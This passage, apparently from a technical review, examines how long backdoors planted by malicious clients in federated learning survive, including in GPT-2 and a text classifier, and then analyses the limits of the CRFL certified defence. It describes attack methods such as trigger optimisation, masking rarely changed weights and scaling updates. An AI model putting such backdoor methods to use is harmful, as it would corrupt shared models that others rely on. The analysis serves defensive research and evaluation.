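SPA, which Zhu and colleagues published in June 2025, goes further than Chameleon in disguising triggered images as members of the target class. The attacker acts when the server selects the malicious client.

The attacker first designs the trigger by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the current global model tends to assign the target label to any image that carries them. A further constraint stops the trigger from distorting the features of images already in the target class.

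Then it trains the local model so that the features of triggered images are distributed like those of genuine target-class images. The training never assigns the target label to triggered images. An additional term keeps the features of ordinary images close to those the global model produced, which protects main-task accuracy.

In the persistence test, three of 100 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random per round. The attack ran from round 2,000 to round 2,100, and honest clients then trained alone until round 3,000. SPA's success rate stayed above 90 percent throughout those last 900 rounds. The backdoor was still working when the experiment ended, so 900 rounds is a lower limit on its lifespan. Zhu and colleagues report similar persistence under six defences, including FLAME and a version of Krum that averages several accepted updates. In another test, a single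 attacker took part in only ten consecutive rounds, and the backdoor lasted whether those rounds were at the start or the end of the 100-round period.

A3FL, which tunes its trigger against the global model, was the only other attack whose backdoor lasted about as long as SPA's. A3FL trains in the ordinary way on triggered images with the target label, so a backdoor can last that long without SPA's feature matching.

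Wang, Wang and colleagues argued in September 2025 that backdoors fade because the main task and the backdoor task share too much of the model. Their attack, EDBA, searches for a trigger that changes the model's output on an image as much as possible. It then trains the local model to give the target label for triggered images, with a penalty for moving far from the global model. The attacker redesigns the trigger whenever the best pattern has changed substantially.

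Wang and colleagues tested persistence on CIFAR-10, with the data divided unevenly among clients and FLAME on the server. Malicious clients took part during the first 400 rounds and then left. EDBA's success rate remained high for more than 1,000 further rounds, while those of Neurotoxin and a plain fixed trigger gradually declined. When they combined their trigger design with Neurotoxin's choice of weights, the backdoor also lasted longer than with Neurotoxin alone. They suggest storing earlier global models so that an operator who later identifies an attacker can undo its contribution. They have tested this only in preliminary trials, and keeping the old models takes substantial resources in large systems.

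The long lifespans of SPA and EDBA were reported by the teams that designed these attacks. Both teams also chose the settings for the rival attacks, and the conflicting results for Neurotoxin and Chameleon show how much such settings matter.

### Rare attacks that outlast constant ones

Zhang and colleagues found on Reddit data that more malicious updates produced a longer-lasting backdoor. Extending an attack from 40 to 100 rounds raised the baseline's lifespan on one trigger from 11 rounds to 55. Lifespans fell when the attacker took part only in every second round. *SDBA* (2024) is designed on the premise that a durable backdoor needs continuous injection over many rounds, and it also avoids weights that tend to change often.

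In August 2026 Kaur and colleagues reported the opposite for video surveillance. Four clients, each representing an agency with its own footage, trained a model to classify videos as normal or anomalous. They used 1,900 real surveillance videos, which a pretrained network had converted into lists of 1,024 numbers. The client with the most data was malicious. It relabelled its anomalous low-light videos as normal so that the model would miss crimes in poor light. In each update, it changed only the 5 to 25 percent of weights that had moved least, then multiplied the update by 1.5.

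Continuous attackers reached an average peak success rate of 77 percent, compared with 57 percent for intermittent attackers, but the intermittent attackers' backdoors lasted longer after the attack ended. With the smallest share of weights and plain federated averaging, the success rate fell below 25 percent after 53 rounds for the continuous attacker and after 250 for the intermittent one. Kaur and colleagues conclude that honest updates dilute a backdoor less easily when it is injected gradually.

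Another possible reason is that honest clients had larger errors to correct after the continuous attack, which reduced accuracy on ordinary videos by 7.5 percent on average, against 1.7 percent for the intermittent one. Correcting those errors may have removed the backdoor too. The low threshold is also a reason for caution, because even a clean model will miss some crimes filmed in the dark, and each miss counts as a success for the attacker. The experiment had only four clients, all of which took part in every round, so the result applies more to a few cooperating organisations than to millions of phones.

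### Which causes the evidence supports

The best-supported explanation for why backdoors fade is that honest clients train on examples resembling the triggered ones. Dai and Li tested this directly by varying those examples, though only for one trigger on one data set. The Neurotoxin experiments also support it. The plain attack lasted eight times as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, and Zhang and colleagues note that each honest client has less data from the affected class on CIFAR-100. When they used photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as the trigger on CIFAR-100, honest clients had almost no relevant data, and the backdoor faded too slowly for the researchers to measure its lifespan.

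The role of rarely changed weights is less certain. Blocking a few percent of the weights did prolong many backdoors, but in tests by Dai and Li a plain attack sometimes lasted just as long. Zhang and colleagues offer curvature as a further explanation. Curvature is how sharply the loss on triggered inputs rises when the weights shift, so a backdoor with lower curvature should survive larger shifts. On CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin reduced the curvature in the steepest direction from 899 to 210, in a run where the backdoor lasted 405 rounds instead of 116. On Sentiment140, it halved the curvature and the backdoor lasted 50% longer. The experiments didn't vary curvature on its own, so they can't show that lower curvature made the backdoors last longer.

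It is also unclear whether larger models hold backdoors longer. Zhang and colleagues suggested that they do after replacing the small network they had used for Reddit with GPT-2, a language model with 120 million weights. Even the plain attack lasted well on GPT-2, and Neurotoxin added little. But the attack on GPT-2 began in round 0, while the attack on the small network began in round 2,000. GPT-2 already predicted 29 percent of next words correctly in round 0, so it had evidently been trained on text beforehand. Its size, its earlier training or the timing of the attack could each explain the difference. When Dai and Li replaced a ResNet-18 with the deeper ResNet-34, the lifespan of the plain striped-wall attack at a threshold of 40 percent fell from 215 rounds to 13.

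GPT-2 was the only text-predicting model in these experiments that came near the scale of a modern language model, and even it is tiny by current standards. Wang and colleagues also attacked a pretrained text network that only classified restaurant and film reviews. The attack's success rate approached 100 percent after a few malicious updates and stayed high after the attacker left. Neither test shows how long a backdoor would last in a large model that writes whole answers.

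The least settled question is how much of the most persistent attacks' success comes from the backdoor they plant. SPA and A3FL both search for pixel patterns that already push the global model towards the target label. Zhu and colleagues call this existing weakness a "natural backdoor". When they removed the trigger search from SPA and kept the feature matching, the success rate at the end of the attack fell from 99.9 to 68 percent, about the same as for a plain attack. Much of what survives 900 honest rounds could therefore be an ordinary adversarial example, which honest training would not remove. Applying the finished trigger to a model that was never attacked would show how much. In the DOPA experiments, this test produced the target label half the time.

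## How smoothing the global model's weights yields a guarantee

An operator can't rely on honest training to erase a backdoor. In Certifiably Robust Federated Learning (CRFL), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2021, the server shrinks the model's weights in every round if they have grown too large, then adds random noise to them. After training, it classifies each input by a vote among many noisy copies of the model, a technique called weight smoothing. Because the server knows how much noise it used, it can calculate how far an attack of a given size could have shifted the vote.

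### Training and voting

A CRFL round begins like any round of federated averaging. The clients train, and the server averages their updates into new weights w_t. The server then clips these weights to a maximum length ρ:

clipped w_t = w_t × min(1, ρ / ‖w_t‖)

A model with only two weights, 3 and 4, has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the limit ρ is 3, the server multiplies both weights by 3/5 and gets 1.8 and 2.4. This doesn't change the predictions of a logistic regression model, because all the class scores shrink by the same factor, but it can change those of a deep network.

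Next, the server adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and sends the noisy model to the clients for the next round. After the last round, it clips the model but adds no noise. Unlike ordinary norm clipping, which limits each client's update, CRFL limits the averaged model, so the server never has to see an individual client's update and can combine CRFL with secure aggregation.

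When an input arrives, the server makes M copies of the finished model, adds fresh noise to each and counts how many copies vote for each class. It returns the class with the most votes. To certify the answer, it also needs the shares that an infinite number of copies would give, and a count of M copies only estimates them. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a share in a random sample is likely to lie from the true share, turns the counts into cautious bounds:

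p_A = (winner's observed share) − √(log(1/α) / 2M)

p_B = (runner-up's observed share) + √(log(1/α) / 2M)

α is the accepted chance that a bound is wrong, and log is the natural logarithm here and below. (The paper mistakenly prints N, its symbol for the number of clients, instead of M.) If p_A is not larger than p_B, the server abstains.

With 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, the correction is 5.9 percentage points. A vote of 900 to 100 then counts as 84.1 to 15.9 percent. Even a unanimous vote counts only as 94.1 to 5.9 percent, so the number of copies limits what the server can certify.

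### The attack that the proof covers

R of the N clients are attackers. They all attack in the same round, t_adv, and behave honestly in every other round. In round t_adv, attacker i alters q_i of the n_i examples in each training batch. Xie and colleagues write an altered example as (x + δ_x, y + δ_y), where x is the input and y is the label. The attacker then trains as an honest client would, for τ_i steps at learning rate η_i, and multiplies the resulting update by the scale factor γ_i.

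An attacker in CRFL's threat model can poison data and scale the resulting update, but can't edit the weights in any other way. This covers the single-round model replacement that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested, apart from their changes to the training procedure. It excludes most later attacks, such as Neurotoxin and Chameleon, which run over many rounds and control which weights change.

The size of the attack, ‖δ‖, includes the change to the label as well as the change to the picture, so the certified radius does not measure the size of the trigger alone. Classifiers usually store a label as a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. Changing a label from "seven" to "one" changes two entries by 1 each, which is a change of length √2, or about 1.41. With labels stored this way, a certified radius below 1.41 covers only small changes to pictures and partial changes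 to labels. It does not cover an attacker who fully relabels even one example, however faint the trigger.

To calculate a radius, the server needs several numbers that only the attackers know. It chooses ρ and σ itself and normally knows each client's share p_i in the average, but it has to assume the number of attackers, the round in which they struck, their scale factors, the fraction of each batch they poisoned, and the number and size of their training steps. The server can tell its clients to take ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01, but attackers don't have to obey. Each radius is therefore conditional on these assumptions. If the attackers had twice the assumed scale factor, for example, the certified radius would be half as large.

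The certificate proves only that two models make the same prediction on a particular input. One is the server's model, which CRFL treats as already poisoned and whose votes the server can count. The other is the model that the same training would have produced without the poisoned examples, which nobody sees. If the clean model would have mistaken a seven for a one, the certified prediction is also a one. If a trigger already fools clean models, as DOPA's often did, a certified prediction can still be the one the attacker wants.

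The clean run in the proof also multiplies the attackers' updates by γ in round t_adv, even though those updates are now honest, so it matches ordinary training only when γ is 1. In the earlier example of a single weight at 0.40, with 20 clients and a scale factor of 20, ordinary honest training gives 0.420 and the attack gives 0.319. The clean run gives 0.439, because the twentieth client's honest update of +0.02 is counted twenty times. The theorem limits the difference between 0.439 and 0.319.

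### How far an attack moves the weights

Both runs are identical until round t_adv, so an attacker starts from the same global model in each. Suppose that changing a training example by δ changes its gradient, which sets the direction and size of its effect on the weights, by at most L × ‖δ‖, where L is a constant that depends on the model and its loss. If the attacker changes q of the n examples in a batch by δ, the average gradient changes by at most (q/n) × L × ‖δ‖. After one training step, the weights therefore differ by at most η × (q/n) × L × ‖δ‖ from what they would have been without the attack.

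Over τ steps these differences add up to at most τ × η × (q/n) × L × ‖δ‖, provided that the ordinary part of each step doesn't push the two local models further apart, which Xie and colleagues secure by assuming a convex loss and a small learning rate. The server then multiplies the difference by the attacker's scale factor and share. Adding up all the attackers gives the largest possible distance between the poisoned and the clean global model:

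Δ ≤ L × Σ p_i γ_i τ_i η_i (q_i/n_i) ‖δ_i‖

Clipping never increases the distance between two models, so the same limit holds afterwards.

In an invented example, one of 20 equal clients is an attacker, so p is 0.05, and the scale factor is 20. The attacker takes ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and alters a tenth of each batch by 0.1. If L is 4, the two global models are at most 4 × 0.05 × 20 × 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.004 apart.

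Whether 0.004 is a lot depends on the noise. Once the server has added it, each run yields a cloud of possible models instead of a single one, and the distance between the centres of the clouds matters only in comparison with their width. The proof measures this with the KL divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. If P and Q are lists of probabilities, it is

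KL(P, Q) = Σ P × log(P/Q)

For two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is Δ² / (2σ²). In the example, σ = 0.01, so the divergence is 0.004² / (2 × 0.01²) = 0.08. Halving σ would raise it to 0.32.

The model from which round t_adv starts is random, because the server added noise in all the earlier rounds. The proof therefore compares the two runs separately for each possible starting model. If every pair of clouds has a divergence of at most 0.08, so do the two mixtures of clouds. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, use the same pairing for a defence that trains on random samples of the data. They match each sample of the clean data with the corresponding sample of the poisoned data, because there are far too many possible samples to handle the mixture as a whole.

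### What later rounds do to the divergence

After round t_adv, every client is honest in both runs, so both distributions of models go through the same local training, averaging, clipping and noise. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same procedure to both distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. This part of the argument holds for any loss function.

The noise makes it shrink. Consider two models that are as far apart as clipping allows. Each has a length of at most ρ, so the distance between them is at most 2ρ. After the server adds noise, they become two clouds whose centres are 2ρ apart, and the midpoint between them lies ρ/σ standard deviations from either centre. The share of each cloud beyond the midpoint is 1 − Φ(ρ/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. The clouds therefore have 2 × (1 − Φ(ρ/σ)) of their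 mass in common, and the rest is

2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1

A sharper version of the data-processing inequality states that at most this fraction of the divergence remains after the round. The reason is easiest to see in a simplified case where the common part is the same for every possible pair of models. A new model drawn from the common part would then carry no information about the old one. With ρ/σ = 2, this would happen in 4.6 percent of cases, so the divergence could persist only through the other 95.4 percent. The common part actually differs from pair to pair, but the inequality still holds.

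The original divergence is multiplied by one such factor for each round from t_adv + 1 to the last round, T. The factor for round T comes from the noise in the final vote.

This step leaves out the effect of honest training, so the factor does not depend on the clients' data or learning rate. Honest training erases some backdoors faster than others, depending on the trigger. The proof has to hold for every trigger within its limits, so it counts only the effect of the noise, which is the same for every backdoor.

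### How much divergence the vote can absorb

A single number now limits the KL divergence between the clean model's cloud of noisy models and the poisoned model's. The vote on a given input depends only on whether each noisy model picks the winner, the runner-up or some other class. Sorting the models into these three groups is another procedure that treats both clouds alike, so the KL divergence between the two sets of vote shares can't exceed that between the clouds.

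The server has estimated the poisoned model's shares as p_A, p_B and p_C = 1 − p_A − p_B. The clean model's shares, a, b and c, are the problem's only three unknowns, even though the network may have millions of weights. The winner could differ only if b can reach a without breaking the limit on the divergence. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham et al., 2020) developed this approach for noisy images. An f-divergence applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the ratio of two probability distributions and averages the result over the second distribution. Choosing f(r) = r log r gives the KL divergence. As Rose and Oprea restate the result, the server finds the smallest possible a − b among all shares within the limit, and the prediction is safe if this value is not negative.

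For the KL divergence, a few lines of algebra solve it. Define

Z = 2√(p_A p_B) + p_C

and consider the tied shares √(p_A p_B)/Z for the winner, the same for the runner-up, and p_C/Z for the rest. For any clean shares a, b and c, the divergence from the poisoned shares is exactly

−log Z + ½ (b − a) log(p_A/p_B) + (the divergence of a, b and c from the tied shares)

The last term is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. The middle term isn't negative either if b has caught up with a, because p_A is larger than p_B. A change of winner therefore needs a divergence of at least −log Z. Since p_C is 1 − p_A − p_B, Z equals 1 − (√p_A − √p_B)², and the limit is

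K = −log(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)

If the divergence is at most K, no other class can overtake the winning class, though one could tie with it at exactly K.

The formula is easy to check when only two classes receive votes, so that p_A + p_B = 1. The nearest tie is then 50 to 50, and no algebra is needed to find it. For a vote of 90 to 10, the divergence of the tie from the vote is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

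The general formula gives −log(1 − (0.949 − 0.316)²) = −log 0.6, which is also 0.511. Both methods give 0.020 for a 60 to 40 split and 1.614 for 99 to 1. The general formula is more useful when there is a third class. If the shares are 60, 20 and 20 percent, K is 0.113, and in the nearest tie the two leading classes have 38.8 percent each and the third has 22.4 percent.

In the invented example, the attack produced a divergence of 0.08, which is enough to overturn a 60 to 40 vote but not a 90 to 10 or 60 to 20 vote. A server that observed 900 votes to 100 among 1,000 copies would have to use the corrected shares of 84.1 and 15.9 percent. These lower K from 0.511 to 0.313, which is still well above 0.08.

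Using the KL divergence makes the result somewhat weaker than it could be. If the two clouds were exact Gaussians, the formula that Cohen and colleagues proved for images would also apply to weights. With a vote of 90 to 10, that formula would allow the clouds' centres to be 1.28σ apart, whereas the KL limit allows 1.01σ, about a fifth less. The loss is similar for votes of 60 to 40 and 99 to 1. The formula depends on the exact ratio between two known distributions, which nobody can write down after several rounds of training, averaging and clipping, but the KL divergence still follows simple rules.

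Rose and Oprea turned to f-divergences for the same reason. Earlier certificates against poisoned data used the exact ratio, so researchers had to write a new proof for each type of noise and attack. With divergences, they can calculate a bound for each part of the procedure and combine the bounds mechanically. Rose and Oprea also point out that one family, the hockey-stick divergences, gives the best possible certificates. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) applies the divergence argument to noise on both the weights and the input. It scores each noisy prediction +1 for the winning class, −1 for the runner-up and 0 for any other class, then looks for the distribution that minimizes the average score.

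### The certified radius

Setting the divergence equal to K and solving for the size of the attack gives the certified radius. If all attackers use changes of the same size ‖δ‖, the formula that Xie and colleagues give is

radius = √( K σ² / (2 R L² S C) )

S = Σ (p_i γ_i τ_i η_i q_i/n_i)², summed over the R attackers

C = the product of (2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1) over all rounds after t_adv

The σ in the numerator is the noise in the attack round, and the server may use different values of ρ and σ in other rounds. For any ‖δ‖ below the radius, the poisoned and clean models give the same answer for the given input. The constant is conservative, since the distance calculated above would put the 2 in the numerator instead of the denominator and double every radius.

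In the invented example, the formula gives a radius of 0.126 for a vote of 90 to 10 and C = 1. Changing one quantity at a time shows how much each affects the radius.

| Change to the invented example | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| None | 0.126 |
| Vote of 99 to 1 | 0.225 |
| Vote of 60 to 40 | 0.025 |
| Two identical attackers instead of one | 0.063 |
| 40 equal clients instead of 20 | 0.253 |
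| Scale factor of 1 instead of 20 | 2.53 |
| A twentieth of each batch poisoned instead of a tenth | 0.253 |
| Twice as many local training steps | 0.063 |
| C = 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.253 |

The radius is inversely proportional to the scale factor γ, the attacker's share, the number of local steps, the learning rate and the poisoned fraction of each batch. If there are several identical attackers, it is also inversely proportional to their number. Adding honest clients reduces each attacker's share, so a larger federation allows a larger radius if the number of attackers and their scale factor stay the same. However, an attacker who knows that the number of clients has doubled can cancel this gain by doubling γ.

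Only the row without scaling has a radius above 1.41, the length of a full label change. In every other row, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who relabels examples and multiplies the update by 20, even with a vote of 99 to 1.

For a given vote, the radius is proportional to σ, but adding noise also makes the vote closer. In a two-class logistic regression with fixed trained weights, a vote of 90 to 10 means that the winning score is ahead by 1.28 standard deviations of the noise. If the server doubles σ, the lead shrinks to 0.64 standard deviations and the vote to about 74 to 26, so K falls from 0.511 to 0.130. The larger σ and the smaller K almost cancel out, and the radius goes from 0.126 to 0.127.

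More noise helps when the vote is close to unanimous, because Hoeffding's correction then keeps p_A well below 1 and the rest of the lead doesn't count toward the certified radius. Beyond that point, extra noise reduces accuracy and barely increases the radius through σ itself.

Tighter clipping lowers C in the formula and can also lower L. For multi-class logistic regression, Xie and colleagues calculate L from the clipping norm, and a smaller norm gives a smaller L. But tighter clipping also makes the weights smaller relative to the noise, which again makes the vote closer.

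### What the factor C contributes in practice

The formula for the radius has C in the denominator, where C is a product of numbers below 1. Xie and colleagues conclude that the radius goes to infinity as the number of training rounds grows. By this reasoning, a server that kept training honestly for long enough could certify its predictions against a trigger of any size. They add that in practice the product may not reach zero because of numerical issues.

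Their own settings for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, suggest a different reason. The clipping norm in round t is 0.1t + 2, and σ is 0.01, so in round 10, when the attack takes place, ρ is 3 and ρ/σ is 300. The clouds around two models at opposite ends of the permitted range then have almost no overlap, and the factor differs from 1 by less than 10^-19,500. Standard double-precision arithmetic rounds the factor to exactly 1 for any ratio above about 8.3, so a computer will report that C never falls. But even an exact calculation would give the same radius to thousands of digits, after any number of rounds anyone could run.

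Even infinitely many training rounds would not help with this schedule. The clipping norm keeps rising while σ stays the same, so each factor is closer to 1 than the one before. A product of infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1 goes to zero only if they don't approach 1 too quickly. Here they approach it so quickly that C always stays indistinguishable from 1, and the radius has a finite limit. The claim of unlimited growth is correct if the server keeps ρ/σ fixed.

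Keeping it fixed at a low enough value has a large drawback. The MNIST model has 7,850 weights (784 pixels times ten classes, plus ten constants). Noise with standard deviation σ on each weight forms a vector of length about √7,850 × σ, or 88.6σ. The next table compares this length with the clipping norm, which is the maximum length of the model's weight vector.

| ρ/σ | Factor per round | C after 50 rounds | Rounds needed to double the radius | Length of noise ÷ clipping norm |
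|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.000000005 | 4 | 89 |
| 2 | 0.954 | 0.10 | 30 | 44 |
| 3 | 0.9973 | 0.87 | 513 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.99994 | 0.997 | about 21,900 | 22 |
| 300 | 1 to 19,500 places | 1 | more than 10^19,000 | 0.3 |

When ρ/σ is 2, fifty honest rounds reduce the divergence to a tenth, which multiplies the radius by 3.2, but the noise vector is 44 times as long as the longest model that clipping allows. When ρ/σ is 4, the noise is still 22 times as long, and fifty rounds raise the radius by less than 0.2 percent. The reduction in divergence depends only on ρ/σ, while the total noise also grows with the number of weights, so the tradeoff is worse for larger models. For the ResNet-18 with 2.7 million weights that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, the noise at a ratio of 2 would be more than 800 times as long as the clipped model.

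These lengths somewhat overstate the damage from the noise, because most of it points in directions that don't affect a given image. A logistic regression's prediction depends on the lead of one class score over another. At a ratio of 2, that lead can be at most two standard deviations of the noise, which would give a vote of about 98 to 2 between the two classes. The model would reach that lead only if it used its whole permitted length to tell those two classes apart, with weights that matched the image perfectly. A tenth of that lead gives a vote of 58 to 42. The model has to separate ten digits in many people's handwriting, so most of its votes would be close.

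The noise also affects what honest clients have taught the model as much as what attackers have. The factor applies to any two starting models, including a well-trained one and an untrained one. If C is small, the model in the last round can hardly depend on anything that happened before the attack, so honest learning from those early rounds is lost along with the backdoor. The clients would have to relearn the task continually from models that consist mostly of noise. At a ratio of 300, the model retains both the honest learning and the backdoor.

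The distributions in the proof also differ from the one the server uses for its vote. The argument about later rounds concerns the distribution of models that would result from repeating the whole training with new noise each time. The server trains once, and at test time it adds noise only around the one model it has. Two distributions can be very similar overall even though a particular model from one is far from a particular model from the other, so a small divergence between them is not enough by itself to determine the result of a vote around a single model.

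For a convex loss and small learning rates, this can be repaired by dropping C. Suppose that the clean run uses the same random numbers as the poisoned run, both for the noise and for the choice of training batches. After the attack, the two models are at most Δ apart. Honest training, averaging and clipping don't increase this distance, and adding the same noise to both models doesn't change it, so the final models are also at most Δ apart. The noise in the vote then gives a divergence of at most Δ² / (2σ²), where σ is now the noise at test time. If the server uses the same σ throughout, the radius is the one that the formula gives with C = 1. With the MNIST settings, this doesn't change the radius, since C was already 1. The guarantee then depends entirely on the distance between the two models, and it holds only as long as honest training doesn't increase that distance.

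## Why the proof needs convexity and what is lost for deep networks

CRFL's theorem assumes that the loss is convex, as it is for logistic regression, the model on which Xie and colleagues tested the method. Most of the attacks described so far targeted deep networks, whose loss is not convex. A server can still clip a deep network's weights, add noise to them and hold a vote, but the theorem no longer guarantees the radius that the server calculates.

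### Where convexity enters

The proof uses convexity only to limit how far a malicious client's local training can drift from honest training in round t_adv. The vote argument doesn't need convexity, because the server can count votes from deep networks as easily as from logistic regressions. Rose and Oprea explain that the stability of a smoothed function depends mainly on how consistent its outputs are under noise, rather than on whether the original function is continuous.

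The argument about later rounds doesn't need convexity either, because it relies only on clipping and noise.

The attacker alters the training data, but CRFL adds noise to the weights, so the proof has to bound how much local training can magnify a change in the data before the server adds the noise. Certificates that add noise to the training data instead don't need this bound, because training can be treated as part of the function being smoothed.

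The server trains one model and takes a vote among noisy copies of it. Convexity matters for this vote in later rounds because the guarantee fails if honest training pushes the clean and poisoned models further apart, which can happen with a deep network. A server could avoid this problem without convexity by training 1,000 times with fresh noise and letting the 1,000 finished models vote, but that would take 1,000 times as much computation.

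### Drift when the loss is convex

The drift is the distance between the attacker's local model and the model that the same client would have trained on clean data. It starts at zero because both begin from the same global model. Let B be the change that the poisoned examples make to the gradient at a given set of weights. In each training step, the poison moves the attacker's model by at most η‖B‖ from where a clean step would have taken it. The drift also depends on how the clean part of the step changes the distance between two models that are already apart.

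Let v and w be the weights of the two models, and h the difference between their clean gradients. After one clean step with learning rate η, the squared distance between them is

‖v − w‖² − 2η (v − w)·h + η²‖h‖²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. In a bowl, the slope never falls from left to right, so the two models move towards each other unless a step is so long that they overshoot. To rule that out, Xie and colleagues also assume that the loss is β-smooth, which means that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance between two sets of weights. A convex, β-smooth loss has a property called co-coercivity:

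(v − w)·h ≥ ‖h‖²/β

The squared distance after the step is therefore at most ‖v − w‖² − η(2/β − η)‖h‖², so the step does not increase the distance if η is at most 2/β. Then only the poison can increase the drift, by at most η‖B‖ per step, so the drift after τ steps is at most ητ‖B‖.

Xie and colleagues give a limit twice as large, 2ητ‖B‖, and require η to be at most 1/β. They work with the squared drift throughout and arrive at

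(new drift)² ≤ (old drift)² + 2η‖B‖ × (old drift) + 2η²‖B‖²

The proof then shows that the drift grows by at most 2η‖B‖ per step. Applying the inequality itself 30 times gives 31.7η‖B‖, while the simplified bound gives 60η‖B‖. Almost all of the extra factor of 2 in the certificate therefore comes from this simplification.

Before CRFL, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) compared two training runs in *Train faster, generalize better* to study how much a trained model depends on any single training example. They replaced one example, ran the same training on both data sets and bounded the distance between the two trained models. For convex losses, their bound grows with the sum of the learning rates, as CRFL's does. If the loss also has at least some minimum curvature everywhere, each step on an example that both data sets share brings the two models closer together, and the bound stops growing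 with the number of steps.

Xie and colleagues observed models moving closer in this way on MNIST. They trained one global model with an attack and one without, and the distance between the two fell in the rounds after the attack. However, both models were logistic regressions, so the result is weak evidence about deep networks.

The MNIST experiments also meet the condition on the learning rate. For logistic regression, β is at most half the squared length of the input. The squared length of an MNIST image is at most 784, when every pixel is white, so β is at most about 392. With the learning rate of 0.001, ηβ is at most about 0.39.

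An attacker can use a learning rate η above 2/β, which is about 0.005 for white images. The proof then no longer limits the drift to linear growth, even though the loss is convex. For example, on the simple convex loss βw²/2, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηβ, so at ηβ = 3 the distance between two models doubles every step.

### Drift without convexity

For a β-smooth loss that isn't convex, Hardt and colleagues show that a clean step can multiply the distance between two models by up to 1 + ηβ. Adding the poison gives

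new drift ≤ (1 + ηβ) × (old drift) + η‖B‖

and after τ steps, starting from zero, the drift is at most

((1 + ηβ)^τ − 1) × ‖B‖/β

Each step adds a little drift, and all the earlier drift grows at the rate ηβ, like compound interest. The next table compares the limits for the numbers of local steps that Xie and colleagues used on MNIST, EMNIST and Lending Club loan records. All values are multiples of η‖B‖.

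| Limit on the drift | MNIST, 30 steps | EMNIST, 70 steps | Loans, 143 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex loss, ητ‖B‖ | 30 | 70 | 143 |
| Convex loss, CRFL's version | 60 | 140 | 286 |
| Smoothness only, ηβ = 0.01 | 35 | 101 | 315 |
| Smoothness only, ηβ = 0.1 | 164 | 7,887 | 8.3 million |
| Smoothness only, ηβ = 1 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10⁴³ |

If clients take few steps and ηβ is small, losing convexity makes almost no difference in the attack round. For 30 steps, the limit without convexity is below CRFL's published one as long as ηβ is under about 0.044. At ηβ = 1, the limit is useless. In the invented example with ten local steps, the radius CRFL certified for a vote of 90 to 10 would fall from 0.126 to 0.0025.

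Smoothness alone can't give a better limit. On a loss shaped like a hilltop, −βw²/2, every clean step multiplies the distance between two models by exactly 1 + ηβ, and with a constant push from the poison, the drift equals the formula. A certificate has to cover this worst case because its assumptions allow it, even though a real network's loss can't be a hilltop everywhere and two real training runs probably drift apart much more slowly.

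The later rounds make the problem much worse, because the server's single vote depends on the distance between the two final models. Fifty honest rounds of 30 steps each make 1,500 steps, and each step can multiply the distance by 1 + ηβ. Over all 1,500 steps, the distance could grow by a factor of 4.5 at ηβ = 0.001 and three million at ηβ = 0.01.

Hardt and colleagues nevertheless proved a useful result for non-convex losses. Training picks examples at random, so it usually takes many steps to reach the one example that differs between the two training sets. Their proof also assumes that the learning rate shrinks over time, to at most c/t in step t for some constant c. The distance between the two models then grows like a power of the number of steps instead of exponentially.

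The first device doesn't help CRFL, because the attacker puts poisoned examples in every batch from the first step of the attack round. The second could help in the honest rounds that follow. If the attack comes after 300 steps and βc = 1, the next 1,500 steps can stretch the distance by a factor of at most 6. But the model would need to learn most of its task early, because by step 300 the learning rate has fallen to 1/300 of its initial value.

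### How strongly a change in the data changes the gradient

The limits above are all multiples of ‖B‖, which is itself at most (q/n) × L × ‖δ‖. Xie and colleagues found a formula for L, the constant that links changes in the data to changes in the gradient, only in the case of multi-class logistic regression with weights of length at most ρ:

L = √(2 + 2ρ + ρ²)

For MNIST, ρ is 3 in the attack round, so L is 4.12. For EMNIST, with ρ = 6.5, it is 7.57.

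The proof of this formula assumes that every input has a length of at most 1. Xie and colleagues scale each feature to lie between 0 and 1, but an image with 79 white pixels, a tenth of the total, still has length 8.9. Repeating their proof for inputs of length up to r gives √(2 + 2rρ + r²ρ²).

A more careful calculation gives a smaller constant L. The gradient for one example is the input multiplied by the prediction error. A small change in the input changes the gradient directly by at most √2 times the size of the change, and through the prediction error by at most rρ/2 times that size. So L is at most √2 + rρ/2. The last column of the next table combines this constant with the sharper drift limit ητ‖B‖ and compares the resulting radius with the one CRFL reports for MNIST.

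| Largest input length r | L from CRFL's steps | L = √2 + rρ/2 | Radius compared with CRFL's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.12 | 2.91 | 2.8 times as large |
| 8.9 | 27.7 | 14.8 | 56 percent |
| 28 | 85.0 | 43.4 | 19 percent |

CRFL's radii are therefore smaller than necessary for inputs of length 1, but larger than this proof supports for ordinary MNIST images. The server can't check the attacker's images, so a strict certificate would have to use r = 28.

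The published constant is in fact too small for some images. Take an image with every pixel at half brightness, which has length 14. There are weights of length 3 that give two of the ten classes almost all the probability, in equal shares, and for which a small change to the image tips the balance. The gradient then changes by 20 times as much as the image, well above 4.12. (Trained weights may be less sensitive, but the certificate has to hold for all weights up to the clipping norm.)

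An operator could shrink every image to length 1 before training. The gradients would also shrink, and the clients would need more steps or a higher learning rate to learn the same thing, either of which would lower the certified radius.

The formula also applies only when the poisoned example and its clean version have the same label. The certificate therefore compares the attack with a run in which the same examples have the same wrong labels but no trigger. In the experiments, the attackers changed labels too, but the size of the attack counted only the trigger, which had length 0.1. By CRFL's constant, such a trigger changes an example's gradient by at most 0.41. Relabelling an image of length 8.9 changes the gradient by 12.6, about thirty times as much.

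### Why deep networks lack usable constants

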